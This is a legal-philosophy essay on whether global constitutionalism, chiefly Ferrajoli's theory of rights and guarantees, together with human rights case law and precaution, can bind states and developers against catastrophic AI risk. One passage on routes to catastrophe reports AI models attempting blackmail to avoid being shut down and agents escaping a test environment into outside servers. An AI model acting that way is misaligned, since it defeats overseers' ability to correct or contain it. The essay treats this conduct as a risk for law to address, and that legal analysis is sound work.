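# Can Global Constitutionalism Ground Binding Guarantees Against Catastrophic AI Risk?

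## Constitutions, guarantees and the AI risks in question

Global constitutionalism is the view that constitutional limits on power should apply, or already partly apply, beyond the state. Inside a country, a constitution limits what parliament and government may do to people, and courts can enforce those limits. Global constitutionalists want comparable enforceable limits on states, and some want them on large companies too. The Italian legal philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli has produced the most developed rights-based version. He argues that a right is ineffective until duties protect it and courts act on breaches. He calls these duties and courts "guarantees".

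The word "guarantee" has lately been used in arguments about artificial intelligence too. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI in his opening statement to the Human Rights Council, *HRC63* (2026). He said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, meaning things too dangerous for anyone to let AI do. He also wanted independent verification. A week later, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" and that the few states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation"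 to make them act responsibly.

Neither text is binding. The Human Rights Council has no power over states, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes, and an open letter has even less force. What would turn a call for guarantees into a guarantee that a government or an AI company could not decline?

### What makes a guarantee binding

A parliament can pass a statute by ordinary majority and repeal it the same way. A treaty binds the states that agreed to it, and many treaties allow a state to leave after giving notice. A constitution, by contrast, settles who may make law, by what procedure and within what limits. Bongiovanni (2014), in *Global Constitutionalism and Legal Theory*, quotes the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet, who describes a constitution as a body of "meta-norms", rules about how officials make, apply, enforce and interpret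 all the lower rules.

The American lawyers Jeffrey Dunoff and Joel Trachtman, whom Bongiovanni also discusses, treat restrictions on what states do at home as ordinary international law. They reserve the word "constitutional" mainly for rules that govern how international law is made, such as the UN Charter rules that empower the Security Council to issue binding decisions. They also count rules that fill a gap globalisation has opened in national constitutions. On this view, a treaty in which the United States and China banned some class of AI system would probably be ordinary law if it did nothing else, and either country could later make a conflicting treaty with another country.

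A constitution is rigid when ordinary legislation cannot override it and a court enforces it against legislation. Ferrajoli (2006), in *Las garantías constitucionales de los derechos fundamentales*, argues that a constitution without this higher rank is just an ordinary law. Rigidity comes in degrees. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that affect certain principles, and Portugal's constitution of 1976 puts fourteen matters beyond amendment. Other constitutions only make amendment harder than passing a statute.

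Courts also differ in what they can do to an unconstitutional law. American judges refuse to apply it in the case before them, but it formally stays in force. Austria gave a constitutional court the power to annul such laws in 1920, and Italy and many other European countries did the same after the Second World War. That model goes back to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a constitution without annulment is not, in a technical sense, "completely binding", a view Ferrajoli shares. By Kelsen's standard, Türk's red lines would be completely binding only if a court, or something like one, could annul a government's decision to permit what they forbid.

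Even a written constitutional limit may have no means of enforcement. Article 11 of the Italian constitution repudiates war, yet Ferrajoli observes that no guarantee supports it, because the Constitutional Court can review statutes and acts of equal rank but not participation in a war. Frontier AI is also closely related to national security, where governments tend to be least willing to accept judicial review.

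Ferrajoli uses homicide to illustrate how guarantees work. The *primary guarantee* of a right is the prohibition or obligation that corresponds to it. For the right to life, this is the criminal law's ban on homicide. The *secondary guarantee* is a court's duty to try and sentence anyone who breaks the ban. For the right to health, the primary guarantee is largely an obligation to provide care, so it requires hospitals as well as judges. A health service, a regulator and a court can all be what Ferrajoli calls institutions of guarantee, which are bodies that protect rights and are independent of elected government.

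The same pairing of ban and court exists at the constitutional level. If a parliament passed a statute that let the police kill suspects at will, it would breach the constitution's ban on such laws, which is a primary guarantee addressed to lawmakers. The constitutional court's duty to annul the statute is the secondary guarantee. Frontier AI would need guarantees at both levels, since a ban on companies does little if their host government can lift it whenever a rival country pulls ahead. In 2006, Ferrajoli found hardly any institutions of guarantee in international law, and the one exception he allowed was the International Criminal Court.

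Binding constitutional guarantees face an old democratic objection. The French revolutionary theorist Emmanuel Sieyès held that a nation can never give up the right to change its constitution, and the French constitution of 1793 provided that one generation cannot subject later ones to its laws. Ferrajoli replies that a rigid constitution ties the hands of the present generation so that it cannot cut off the hands of future ones. As evidence, he cites the fascist movements that won power democratically and then abolished democracy. Türk makes a related complaint in his open letter, that people now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of decisions about AI in which they have no say. But Ferrajoli's reply assumes that the constitution belongs to a people, and it is not obvious that the world has one.

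### Versions of global constitutionalism

Global constitutionalists disagree about how much the lack of such a people should worry them, partly because they want to constitutionalise different things. *Brief Critical Reflections and Dialogues on Luigi Ferrajoli’s Work* places Kant, Kelsen and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas among Ferrajoli's predecessors. Kant proposed a federation of free peoples in 1795 and distrusted the idea of a world state. Kelsen gave international law primacy over the law of states. Habermas would constitutionalise peace and basic human rights under a reformed UN and leave most other matters to negotiation. Anne Peters, a German international lawyer, starts from international law as it stands. She finds that it is developing constitutional features, in good part through the work of judges, and she wants to extend them. These features are more rights for individuals,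 norms that no treaty may override, and more open procedures.

The legal theorist Mattias Kumm seeks the standards by which people judge whether any public authority, national or international, is legitimate. He argues that a democratic vote at home cannot by itself justify carbon emissions that affect people abroad. His argument extends fairly readily to frontier AI. If a model trained in one country could kill people in every other, the consent of that country's voters does little to justify training it.

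Ferrajoli goes further than any of them and wants a written, rigid constitution for the whole planet. His reason, according to the abstract of Ferrajoli (2024), *A Constitution of the Earth, to Save Humanity*, is that national governments leave off their agendas problems whose solution is crucial for human survival. He is something of an outlier. According to Bongiovanni, scholars in the field have mostly given up looking for a single formal constitution and think one is probably not even desirable. Sceptics such as the German constitutional lawyer Dieter Grimm object to the milder versions too. They hold that no global political community exists that could give itself a constitution, and that international law gets its legitimacy from the consent of states. On their view, talk of a global constitution hides the fact that this consent is weakening.

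Scholars in the field have also raised doubts. *Global constitutionalism and/as enlightenment*, an editorial by Holley, Wiener and colleagues (2026) in the journal *Global Constitutionalism*, describes global constitutionalism as a strategic response to crisis. It also repeats the historian Richard Whatmore's warning that people who respond to a crisis in the name of peace can become fanatics. Anyone who proposes constitutional guarantees to protect humanity from AI should probably keep that warning in mind.

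### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse, accident or its own behavior.

Misuse means that someone who wants to do harm gets help from a model, for example in designing a biological weapon. An accident is an unintended failure of a system that people depend on. Türk's office has warned of AI failures that disrupt infrastructure, communications and democratic systems, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Türk had this in mind when he told the Council that AI is too powerful if it escapes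 its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Testers at more than one company have already seen models attempt something like blackmail, The Next Web notes, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Katanich (2026) recounts in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*.

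The routes overlap. An agent's escape from a badly built test environment, for example, is both an accident and a small loss of control. Lawyers still have reason to distinguish the routes, because a different person might owe a duty in each. That person may be the operator in an accident, or the user in a case of misuse, where the developer who supplied the model may share the blame. When a system acts on its own, no human chose the harm, and it is unsettled who would be liable. A duty meant to cover that case has to apply earlier, when a company decides to train or release the model.

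The UN and national governments have taken AI risk seriously enough to back two expert reports. In July 2026 a panel of 40 experts published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in a statement carried by the United Nations that science "currently cannot guarantee" against a catastrophe as systems grow more capable, whether a system causes it by itself or somebody misuses one. Governments also commissioned a separate review, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named someone to its advisory panel. Bengio chairs that review too, so the two reports are not entirely independent.

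Bengio uses "guarantee" to mean an assurance that something will not happen, while Ferrajoli uses it to mean a duty. People breach duties; for example, homicide still happens even though the law bans it. Türk's phrase "cast-iron guarantees" conflates the two meanings. Law cannot provide the assurance that science lacks, but it could require a company to hold back until the assurance is better.

AI developers have been at least as blunt as officials. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for AI red lines at the UN, and The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) lists scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that companies should take the time needed for adequate safeguards. Global Issues reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and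 xAI agreed. Days before the essay was published, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Such statements are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because executives may gain from describing their product as world-changing and Türk was relying on what insiders say. The statements are much better evidence of whether the people in charge could foresee the harm, which is often the first thing a court asks. After September 2026, neither the leading companies nor the governments that host them could easily claim they had no warning.

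### Four tests for a guarantee

A binding guarantee against catastrophic AI risk has to pass four tests, and failing any one of them is enough to sink it.

1. Does a duty exist? Some rule of law must require a state or a company to prevent the catastrophe. Recommendations and voluntary pledges fail here. Ferrajoli would derive the duty from rights that states have already recognised. The nearest thing to red lines in binding law is the list of practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. As The Next Web notes, every item on that list concerns how someone uses AI on people, such as social scoring, and none limits what a system may be capable of.

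2. Does the duty reach the developers? Human rights treaties bind states, while companies build the models. Türk's open letter takes the indirect route, through the host state. That route has few entrances. Frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar told UN News (2026), meaning the United States and China. A treaty that neither of them joined would miss nearly all of the companies in question.

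3. Can anyone find a breach in time? A homicide leaves a body, and the trial can come afterwards. A dangerous model may show nothing unusual from outside the company, and no court can repair an extinction. The UN panel described a dilemma in which policymakers need robust evidence before they regulate and the evidence struggles to keep up with the technology, according to Business Standard (2026). The UN Secretary-General asked in July 2026 for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems, in remarks that the United Nations published. He was asking for something that states had yet to agree on.

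4. Will the powerful comply? When a constitutional court annuls a statute, it relies on police, ministries and lower courts to stop applying it. Nobody plays that part above states, least of all above the two that host the frontier companies. Türk himself won his second term in July 2026 against the opposition of Moscow and Washington.

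## How Ferrajoli derives duties from rights

Ferrajoli thinks states have already accepted most of the duties that a binding guarantee would need, because those duties follow from rights they have recognised. He makes this argument in *Principia Iuris* (2007), a three-volume theory of law and democracy set out in postulates, definitions and theorems. If he is right, a state that recognises the right to life already has a duty about dangerous AI, and what remains is to work out what that duty requires.

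### From expectation to duty

Ferrajoli starts from the expectation, a notion that lawyers seldom use. *Expectativas y garantías. Primeras tesis de una teoría axiomatizada del Derecho*, published ten years before the book, defines a right as an expectation, in the holder's own interest, that somebody else do something or refrain from something. A patient's right to treatment is a positive expectation, and the right not to be killed is a negative one. An expectation in this sense is not a prediction. People in a town full of burglars have a legal expectation that nobody will enter their homes, even though they predict that somebody will.

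Ferrajoli calls a right fundamental when it belongs to everyone alike. The right to life is fundamental in this sense, but a lender's right to repayment is not, because it belongs only to that lender. The definition specifies who holds a fundamental right, but not what it is a right to. In *Diritti fondamentali e democrazia nella teoria di Ferrajoli*, the Italian political philosopher Bovero accepts Ferrajoli's definition of a right but finds his definition of a fundamental right incomplete. He would include a feature that Norberto Bobbio, Ferrajoli's teacher, thought typical of such rights, which is that modern constitutions put them before duties.

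In the derivation, P(x) means that the law permits x, ¬x means leaving x undone, and E(x) means that somebody has a legal expectation that another person do x.

1. P(x) ∨ P(¬x). The law permits an act or permits its omission, and it may permit both.
2. E(x) ↔ ¬P(¬x). An expectation of x exists exactly when somebody else may not leave x undone.
3. Suppose E(x). Then ¬P(¬x) by line 2, and so P(x) by line 1. An act that a person may do and may not omit is an obligation, so E(x) ↔ O(x).
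4. Put ¬x for x in line 2, which gives E(¬x) ↔ ¬P(x). An act that a person may omit and may not do is forbidden, so E(¬x) ↔ F(x).

The obligations in line 3 and the prohibitions in line 4 are the primary guarantees. For example, the right to life yields the ban on killing. Secondary guarantees have the same structure. A breach of the obligation O(x) or the prohibition F(x) creates an expectation E(s), where s is the punishment of an unlawful act or the annulment of an invalid one. A court then has the matching obligation O(s).

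E(s) does not follow logically from the breach, though. Ferrajoli says that a right does not imply the existence of a court or of a power to sue in it, and that both have to be enacted through legislation. The right to life, for example, logically implies only a prohibition on killing.

The derivation depends almost entirely on line 2, which is an assumption. Martini (2026), in *A Constituição da Terra como horizonte civilizatório*, lists it as the third of the book's sixteen postulates. In *Principia iuris. Una discusión teórica*, a reply to critics, Ferrajoli treats both postulates and definitions as choices that his method makes explicit, and says his definitions are neither true nor false, only more or less adequate. A lawyer who thinks people can hold rights that oblige nobody will reject line 2.

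Line 2 also does not specify who owes the duty. Articles 4 and 32 of the Italian constitution proclaim rights to work and to health without naming who must provide them. For the right to life, the duty-bearers are easier to identify, because Ferrajoli classes it as a right held against everyone. The prohibition on killing would then cover companies as well as governments. Ferrajoli's draft world constitution, as Martini quotes it, similarly addresses its ban on violating liberties to "each and all".

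### What no majority may decide

Because a prohibition that parliament can repeal is a weak guarantee, Ferrajoli (2022), in *Il futuro del costituzionalismo*, separates a sphere of the decidable, which belongs to elected majorities, from a sphere of the undecidable, which does not. The undecidable includes both what no majority may decide, such as restricting freedom of speech, and what no majority may leave undecided, above all the satisfaction of social rights. For example, a parliament may choose how to pay for hospitals, but not whether to provide health care.

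The right to life both limits what a majority may decide and requires it to make certain decisions. Ferrajoli (2025), in *El actual significado del garantismo*, says that legislators must introduce guarantees for life and peace as well as for social rights, whichever majority is in power. He often quotes the French constitution of 1795, in which "the declaration of rights contains the obligations of the legislators". No majority may legalise an act likely to kill people, and parliament must also regulate such acts. With a new technology, parliament is more likely to fail in the duty to regulate.

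In *El proyecto de un constitucionalismo global como alternativa realista*, Ferrajoli (2024) argues that a constitution can legitimately bind a majority because it protects everyone, including people who would rather not have the protection, and that it does not matter whether a people willed it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt held instead that a constitution expresses the political unity of a people and cannot exist without one. Ferrajoli replies that even democratic countries lack such unity, since their citizens disagree and belong to different classes and parties. He adds that the need for a constitution grows with the differences among the people it covers. He therefore sees the absence of a world community as a reason for a world constitution, while Grimm and other sceptics see it as a reason against one.

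This answer explains why a minority that lost every vote should still want a constitution, but not who may write one or who settles disagreements about what protects everyone. Some people would stop a dangerous training run to save lives, and others would let it proceed because they expect the model to help cure diseases. Both can appeal to the right to life. Ferrajoli also appeals to a people, which he would not need to do if protection alone made a constitution legitimate. In the same essay he says that shared threats have created a global people for the first time in history, and in his 2022 article he names the people of the Earth as the author of the future constitution.

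Ferrajoli's critic Anna Pintore calls fundamental rights "insatiable" because every addition leaves less for voters to decide. Ferrajoli replies that voting itself depends on rights. People cannot form a free political will unless they can speak and meet, and they cannot make much use of those freedoms without food and schooling. This reply works well for the right to life itself, but less well for a detailed rule on AI training that someone claims to derive from it, because reasonable voters may reject one of the steps in the derivation.

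### Four extensions, and where an AI developer falls

European constitutions adopted after the Second World War limit public power within a single state. Ferrajoli wants to extend constitutional limits in four directions: upwards to the supranational level, outwards to private economic power, from liberties to social rights, and from rights to fundamental goods such as drinking water and essential medicines. The list has grown since Cauduro (2021) counted three extensions, without social rights, in *Perché una Costituzione della Terra?*, a review of a book Ferrajoli published that year.

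A private AI developer falls most clearly under the extension to private power. Ferrajoli holds that constitutional lawyers built their limits against governments and neglected companies. According to a translator's note to his 2025 article, he reasons that market freedoms are fundamental rights but also powers, because people who use them produce legal effects for others as well as for themselves. A company that trains and sells a model is plainly using such a power.

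Cauduro sees the balance between the public sphere and private autonomy as the main theoretical problem with this extension. Public bodies can protect people from private power only while the public and private spheres remain separate. If a company owed everything that a state owes, it would begin to look like a government and could claim a government's authority to make decisions. The sensible reading is probably that a developer owes the negative duties, such as not killing people, and that the positive duties stay mostly with the state.

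The supranational extension matters to developers because companies can move. Ferrajoli complains that multinationals, which states once made compete with each other, now make states compete by investing wherever taxes are low and rules are weak. A developer facing a strict national law on training could also try to move somewhere with weaker rules, although data centres are harder to move than money.

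The other two extensions hardly apply to AI developers. Social rights require public institutions to provide services. Ferrajoli wants to keep fundamental goods from being bought up or destroyed, but his examples don't include AI models. Adding them would push towards spreading powerful models more widely, because that extension is meant to give everyone access, and most people worried about catastrophic AI risk want the opposite.

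### Rights on paper

A loan creates the lender's claim and the borrower's debt in a single act, but Ferrajoli points out that fundamental rights and their duties are not created together. A constitution can proclaim a right to health years before any statute obliges anyone to treat a patient. A real country's law can therefore depart from the logic of lines 1 to 4 in two ways. A *lacuna* is the unlawful absence of a guarantee that a recognised right requires. An *antinomy* is a conflict between a lower norm and a valid higher norm, such as a statute that punishes speech the constitution protects. In *Proyectar el futuro*, Ferrajoli finds both throughout international law. Autocratic governments keep repressive laws that contradict human rights treaties, and hardly anyone has created institutions to carry out those treaties.

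Ferrajoli's critics deny that the lacunae exist. Their objection goes back to Kelsen, who held that a right is either only the reflection of someone's duty or the power to trigger a sanction by going to court. By either definition, there is no right where there is no duty and no access to a court. According to Ferrajoli, the Italian scholars Riccardo Guastini and Danilo Zolo use this argument against his theory. They say that when a constitution proclaims a right and no law creates the matching duty, nothing is missing, because the right never existed. Guastini adds that Ferrajoli must either stop defining a right as an expectation with a matching duty or admit that unguaranteed rights do not exist.

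Both sides accept that such a right remains "on paper", a phrase Ferrajoli uses himself, but they disagree about whether it is law. Ferrajoli gives two reasons for thinking it is. First, Kelsen himself taught that a legal norm exists once a competent body has enacted it. If a norm also needed guarantees to exist, many social rights and almost all the human rights in treaties would not be law, even though states adopted them by the proper procedure. Second, Ferrajoli follows Bovero in arguing that a constitution outranks statutes. If a constitutional right existed only once parliament implemented it, parliament could repeal the constitution by failing to legislate.

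The second reason seems to me close to decisive.

It does not fully answer Guastini, however. Ferrajoli replies that an unguaranteed right does have a matching duty, which is the legislature's duty to introduce the missing guarantees. He calls this an "obligation to oblige". But line 4 was supposed to yield a prohibition on killing, and an obligation to enact that prohibition is a different duty with a different bearer. Until the legislature acts, a company that does the harmful thing may have broken no rule. Ferrajoli more or less concedes this when he writes that the duties can be deduced in theory but exist in law only once somebody has enacted them. His theorems therefore provide a standard for judging a legal system, but they don't show which duties are in force.

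Judges might fill some of the gaps. In *Fundamental Rights*, Ferrajoli (2001) says interpreters as well as legislators have a duty to fill them. But in his 2025 article he insists that judges find the law and do not create it, which leaves them little room to set up a licensing regime for AI.

Nobody can enforce an obligation to legislate, and Ferrajoli himself calls it a weak guarantee. A constitutional court can annul an unconstitutional statute, but it has nothing to annul when the statute is missing. Portugal's constitution lets the court notify the legislature of the gap, and Brazil's adds a call to act within thirty days, but neither lets the court write the missing law itself. The obligation to legislate is therefore not completely binding by Kelsen's annulment test, which Ferrajoli accepts.

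Ferrajoli could give a better defence than he does. Every legal system ends in a duty that nobody enforces. If a higher court polices the legislature, somebody must police the higher court, and Hobbes already used this regress to argue against putting judges over the sovereign. If enforcement were necessary for a duty to bind, no constitutional court would have any duties. But this defence is weaker in international law, where the unenforced duty comes before there is any ban, regulator or court, rather than at the top of a working constitutional system whose officials mostly comply. There is also no world legislature to bear this duty, so states would have to fill the gap together by treaty, and each can truthfully say that it cannot do so alone.

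The obligation to legislate still has some uses. A government that has recognised the right to life cannot describe its failure to protect people as a free policy choice, and its opponents can call the failure unlawful as well as unwise. Once a legislature has enacted a protection, a court could in principle annul a later repeal, although Ferrajoli notes that many countries lack the means to stop legislators dismantling social protections. None of this would stop a training run next month. The obligation is binding as a standard for criticising governments, but it becomes a guarantee only when a legislature fulfils it.

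### From the right to life to a training run

AI is not among the five global emergencies that Ferrajoli listed in 2024, which include nuclear war and the treatment of migrants. But his 2025 article applies his method to another dangerous technology, arguing that peace and the right to life require a worldwide criminal ban on making, selling and possessing weapons. The right to life forbids killing, and he extends this to a ban on manufacture by adding factual claims that firearms kill about 400,000 people a year and that without weapons wars would be impossible and homicides would fall steeply. Someone who doubts these claims can therefore accept the right but reject the ban.

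The same kind of argument for AI might start with p, the probability that a planned training run leads to any given person's death, and r, the highest such risk that anyone may impose on others.

| Step | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone has a legal expectation that nobody kill them. | Enacted law |
| 2 | No state or company may kill. | Line 4 of the derivation |
| 3 | The run could cause deaths, through misuse, accident or loss of control. | **Fact** |
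| 4 | The risk to each person is p. | **Probability** |
| 5 | Nobody may impose a risk of death above r. | A value judgment about risk |
| 6 | If p is above r, the company must not start the run. | Steps 3 to 5 |
| 7 | The company must estimate p before it starts. | Step 6, and the **factual** premise that testing and analysis reveal something about p |
| 8 | The state must enact the duties in steps 6 and 7, and must obey step 6 in its own projects. | The obligation to legislate, and the **factual** premise that companies will not reliably restrain themselves |
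| 9 | The state must have an independent body check p. | Step 8, and the **factual** premise that a company's own estimate is not reliable enough |

Step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps. A prohibition on killing does not entail a prohibition on every act that might kill, or nobody could drive a car. Somebody has to choose the threshold r, because the right to life does not specify one. Ferrajoli would presumably leave the estimate of p to independent experts, since he says of courts that no majority can make a false statement true. But r is not a fact that experts could estimate. If parliament chooses it, the most important term in the guarantee returns to the sphere of the decidable, and a majority that wants the model badly enough can set r high.

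Rights belong to individuals, so a limit on each person's risk is the natural reading, but it is lenient towards a small chance of killing everyone. Suppose r is one in a million, and a run carries a chance just below that of killing all eight billion people alive. The run passes, although the expected number of deaths is almost 8,000. A factory that exposed each of a town's 80,000 people to a one-in-ten chance of death would have about the same expected number of deaths, but it would fail because the risk to each person would be 100,000 times the limit. A regulator could count expected deaths instead, but that would be a calculation about total welfare and would need a justification beyond each person's right.

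Step 4 may be harder still, because nobody can measure p well. Bengio's statement that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophe does not give a value for p. When p is unknown, the company may not train if it must show that p is below r, but the run goes ahead if the state must show that p is above r. The right to life does not determine who carries this burden of proof, and a legislature that assigns it largely decides whether the run is allowed.

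The causal claim in step 3 is easiest to defend when one company's run would be dangerous by itself. With misuse, the deaths also depend on another person's choice. Ferrajoli holds arms makers morally co-responsible for killings with their weapons, but guns are made to shoot, whereas a general-purpose model has many harmless uses. In a race among several companies, each run may stay below r while the race as a whole does not. That would resemble what Ferrajoli calls a system crime, mass harm that political and economic systems cause and that nobody can attribute to particular persons. The company's duty in step 6 then no longer applies, and only a state, or several states together, can limit the total risk.

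These doubts weaken the duty to stop much more than the duties to investigate. Step 6 requires p to be above r, while steps 7 and 9 require only a serious possibility that it is and some reason to think that investigating will help. A state that accepts the right to life but disputes every estimate of catastrophic risk would still have trouble explaining why nobody should check before the run begins.

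## Whether human rights law already obliges states to prevent AI catastrophe

Ferrajoli's derivation ends in a duty to legislate that no court can enforce. International human rights bodies have gone somewhat further. They read the right to life as requiring states to protect people from harm by others, as well as to refrain from killing them. They have found governments in breach of these duties to protect, called *positive obligations*, where a protective rule was missing or where officials ignored an existing one. If these obligations cover frontier AI, a state that leaves its developers unregulated may already be breaking the law.

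*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to prevent AI catastrophe. Few lawyers had looked at the question before. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, introduced six articles on AI and the right to life, covering weapons, humanitarian aid, space and supply chains, and remarked that no in-depth research on the link between the two existed.

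1. Precaution is a general principle of international law. When an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting.
2. The right to life, which binds states through treaties and custom, carries positive obligations to prevent deaths.
3. Precaution is part of those obligations, so they extend to grave threats whose probability nobody knows.
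4. AI may threaten human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but nobody can rule it out.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, whether a public body or a company develops it.

The conclusion is weaker than a ban. It requires states to regulate, and the three authors deliberately leave open what the regulation should contain.

### Is precaution law?

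The usual wording of the precautionary principle comes from the non-binding 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Many environmental treaties contain a similar provision.

Druzin and colleagues infer from these treaties, and from scholars such as Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, that precaution now applies to dangerous technology in general, but the authorities are more divided than this suggests. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do because they believe the law requires it. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The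 WTO's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all of these sources, mostly in footnotes.

In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules but stopped short of declaring it a rule of customary international law. The principle is more firmly established in the European Union, whose courts apply it to public health and consumer safety. Worldwide, extending it from the environment to AI is still a proposal.

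Lawyers who accept the precautionary principle also disagree about what it does. On the weakest reading, it only permits a state to act. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body let governments rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it came from qualified and respected sources. That ruling would help a country defend restrictions on AI against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige any country to impose them. In 2011 the law of the sea tribunal went further, holding that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make a serious effort but not to succeed.

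The strictest version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so a developer must show that its product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because the developer holds most of the information. They concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* (2010) the ICJ declined to read one into a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. The principle therefore does not currently settle who bears the burden of proof for a training run.

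Critics object that precaution ignores the costs of regulation. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, who makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even then, Sunstein wants governments to choose the cheapest effective measures. His exception counts against McGinnis's advice to wait, but it is an argument about good policy, so it cannot show that states have accepted a legal duty.

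Human rights bodies have their own tests for when a state must act against a threat to life, and some of these tests can be met despite considerable uncertainty. The argument that human rights law already obliges states to prevent AI catastrophe therefore doesn't depend on a separate principle of precaution.

### What counts as a threat to life

*Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, shot and wounded the boy, and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable measures when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone's criminal acts. The family lost because it could not point to a time when the police should have known of such a risk. The Court has since extended the duty to members of the public who could not be identified in advance.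 But a dissenting judge in a 2016 case took "real and immediate" to mean a risk that is substantial and not remote or fanciful, and a government lawyer would argue that extinction by AI is both remote and fanciful.

For dangerous activities, the Court uses a different test. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul where methane exploded in 1993 and killed 39 people in the slum below. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier. The Court held that a state must regulate any activity that may endanger life, whoever runs it, before anyone is hurt. According to Druzin and colleagues, the rules must cover the activity's licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require its operators to take practical safety measures. Applied to frontier AI, these requirements would amount to a fairly complete regulatory regime.

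*Budayeva v Russia* (2008) applied similar reasoning to a natural hazard. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz after officials had left its damaged defences unrepaired and ignored requests for warning posts. The threat therefore need not come from a person, which matters for an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. States may choose how to protect people, and the Court will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. AI is a dangerous human activity, however, and the Court allows states less latitude for those than for natural disasters.

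Druzin and colleagues treat these as precautionary rulings, which is only partly right. Everyone knew that methane explodes and that mud slides down that valley, but not when it would happen or who would die. With AI, experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

A closer analogy may be *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence. They failed because they could not show a danger that was specific, grave and, above all, imminent. The case shows how judges may respond to an applicant who fears a very unlikely disaster at a plant that is working normally. However, it concerned access to a court, not the right to life, so it does not settle what precautions Switzerland owed the residents.

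The UN Human Rights Committee, whose experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has the most accommodating test. Its 2019 interpretation of the right to life, General Comment 36, asks states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can result in loss of life. A state can be in breach even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorses a precautionary approach, though in the context of the environment and climate. A general comment carries weight with lawyers but does not bind states as the Covenant does.

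The Committee has been cautious in applying this test to distant threats. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about sea-level rise, as evidence that a threat 10 to 15 years away can count. The Committee did consider that threat, and it found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to private life and culture. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government that was slow to regulate AI could cite the same decision in its defence.

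### How climate law stretched the tests

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that their government had done too little about climate change. The problem had looked like a poor fit for human rights law because every country contributes to it, the worst harm lies in the future, and no single policy would prevent it. The court based its ruling on the right to private and family life. It left open whether the right to life also applied, although it drew on principles from both rights. It faulted Switzerland for, among other things, never having quantified a limit on its national emissions.

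That ruling required only that reasonable measures the state had failed to take could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. It did not require proof that better Swiss policy would have prevented any particular heatwave. The Court also let an association sue for people whose individual claims would have failed.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its 2025 advisory opinion, which recognised a right to a healthy climate and called on states to exercise heightened due diligence, including when they supervise companies. It also placed the ban on irreversible damage to the global ecosystem among the norms that no treaty may override. The Court's reasoning concerned the natural balance that supports life on Earth. It does not cover a technology merely because the technology is dangerous, although lawyers may want to extend the ban to AI on the ground that extinction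 is also irreversible.

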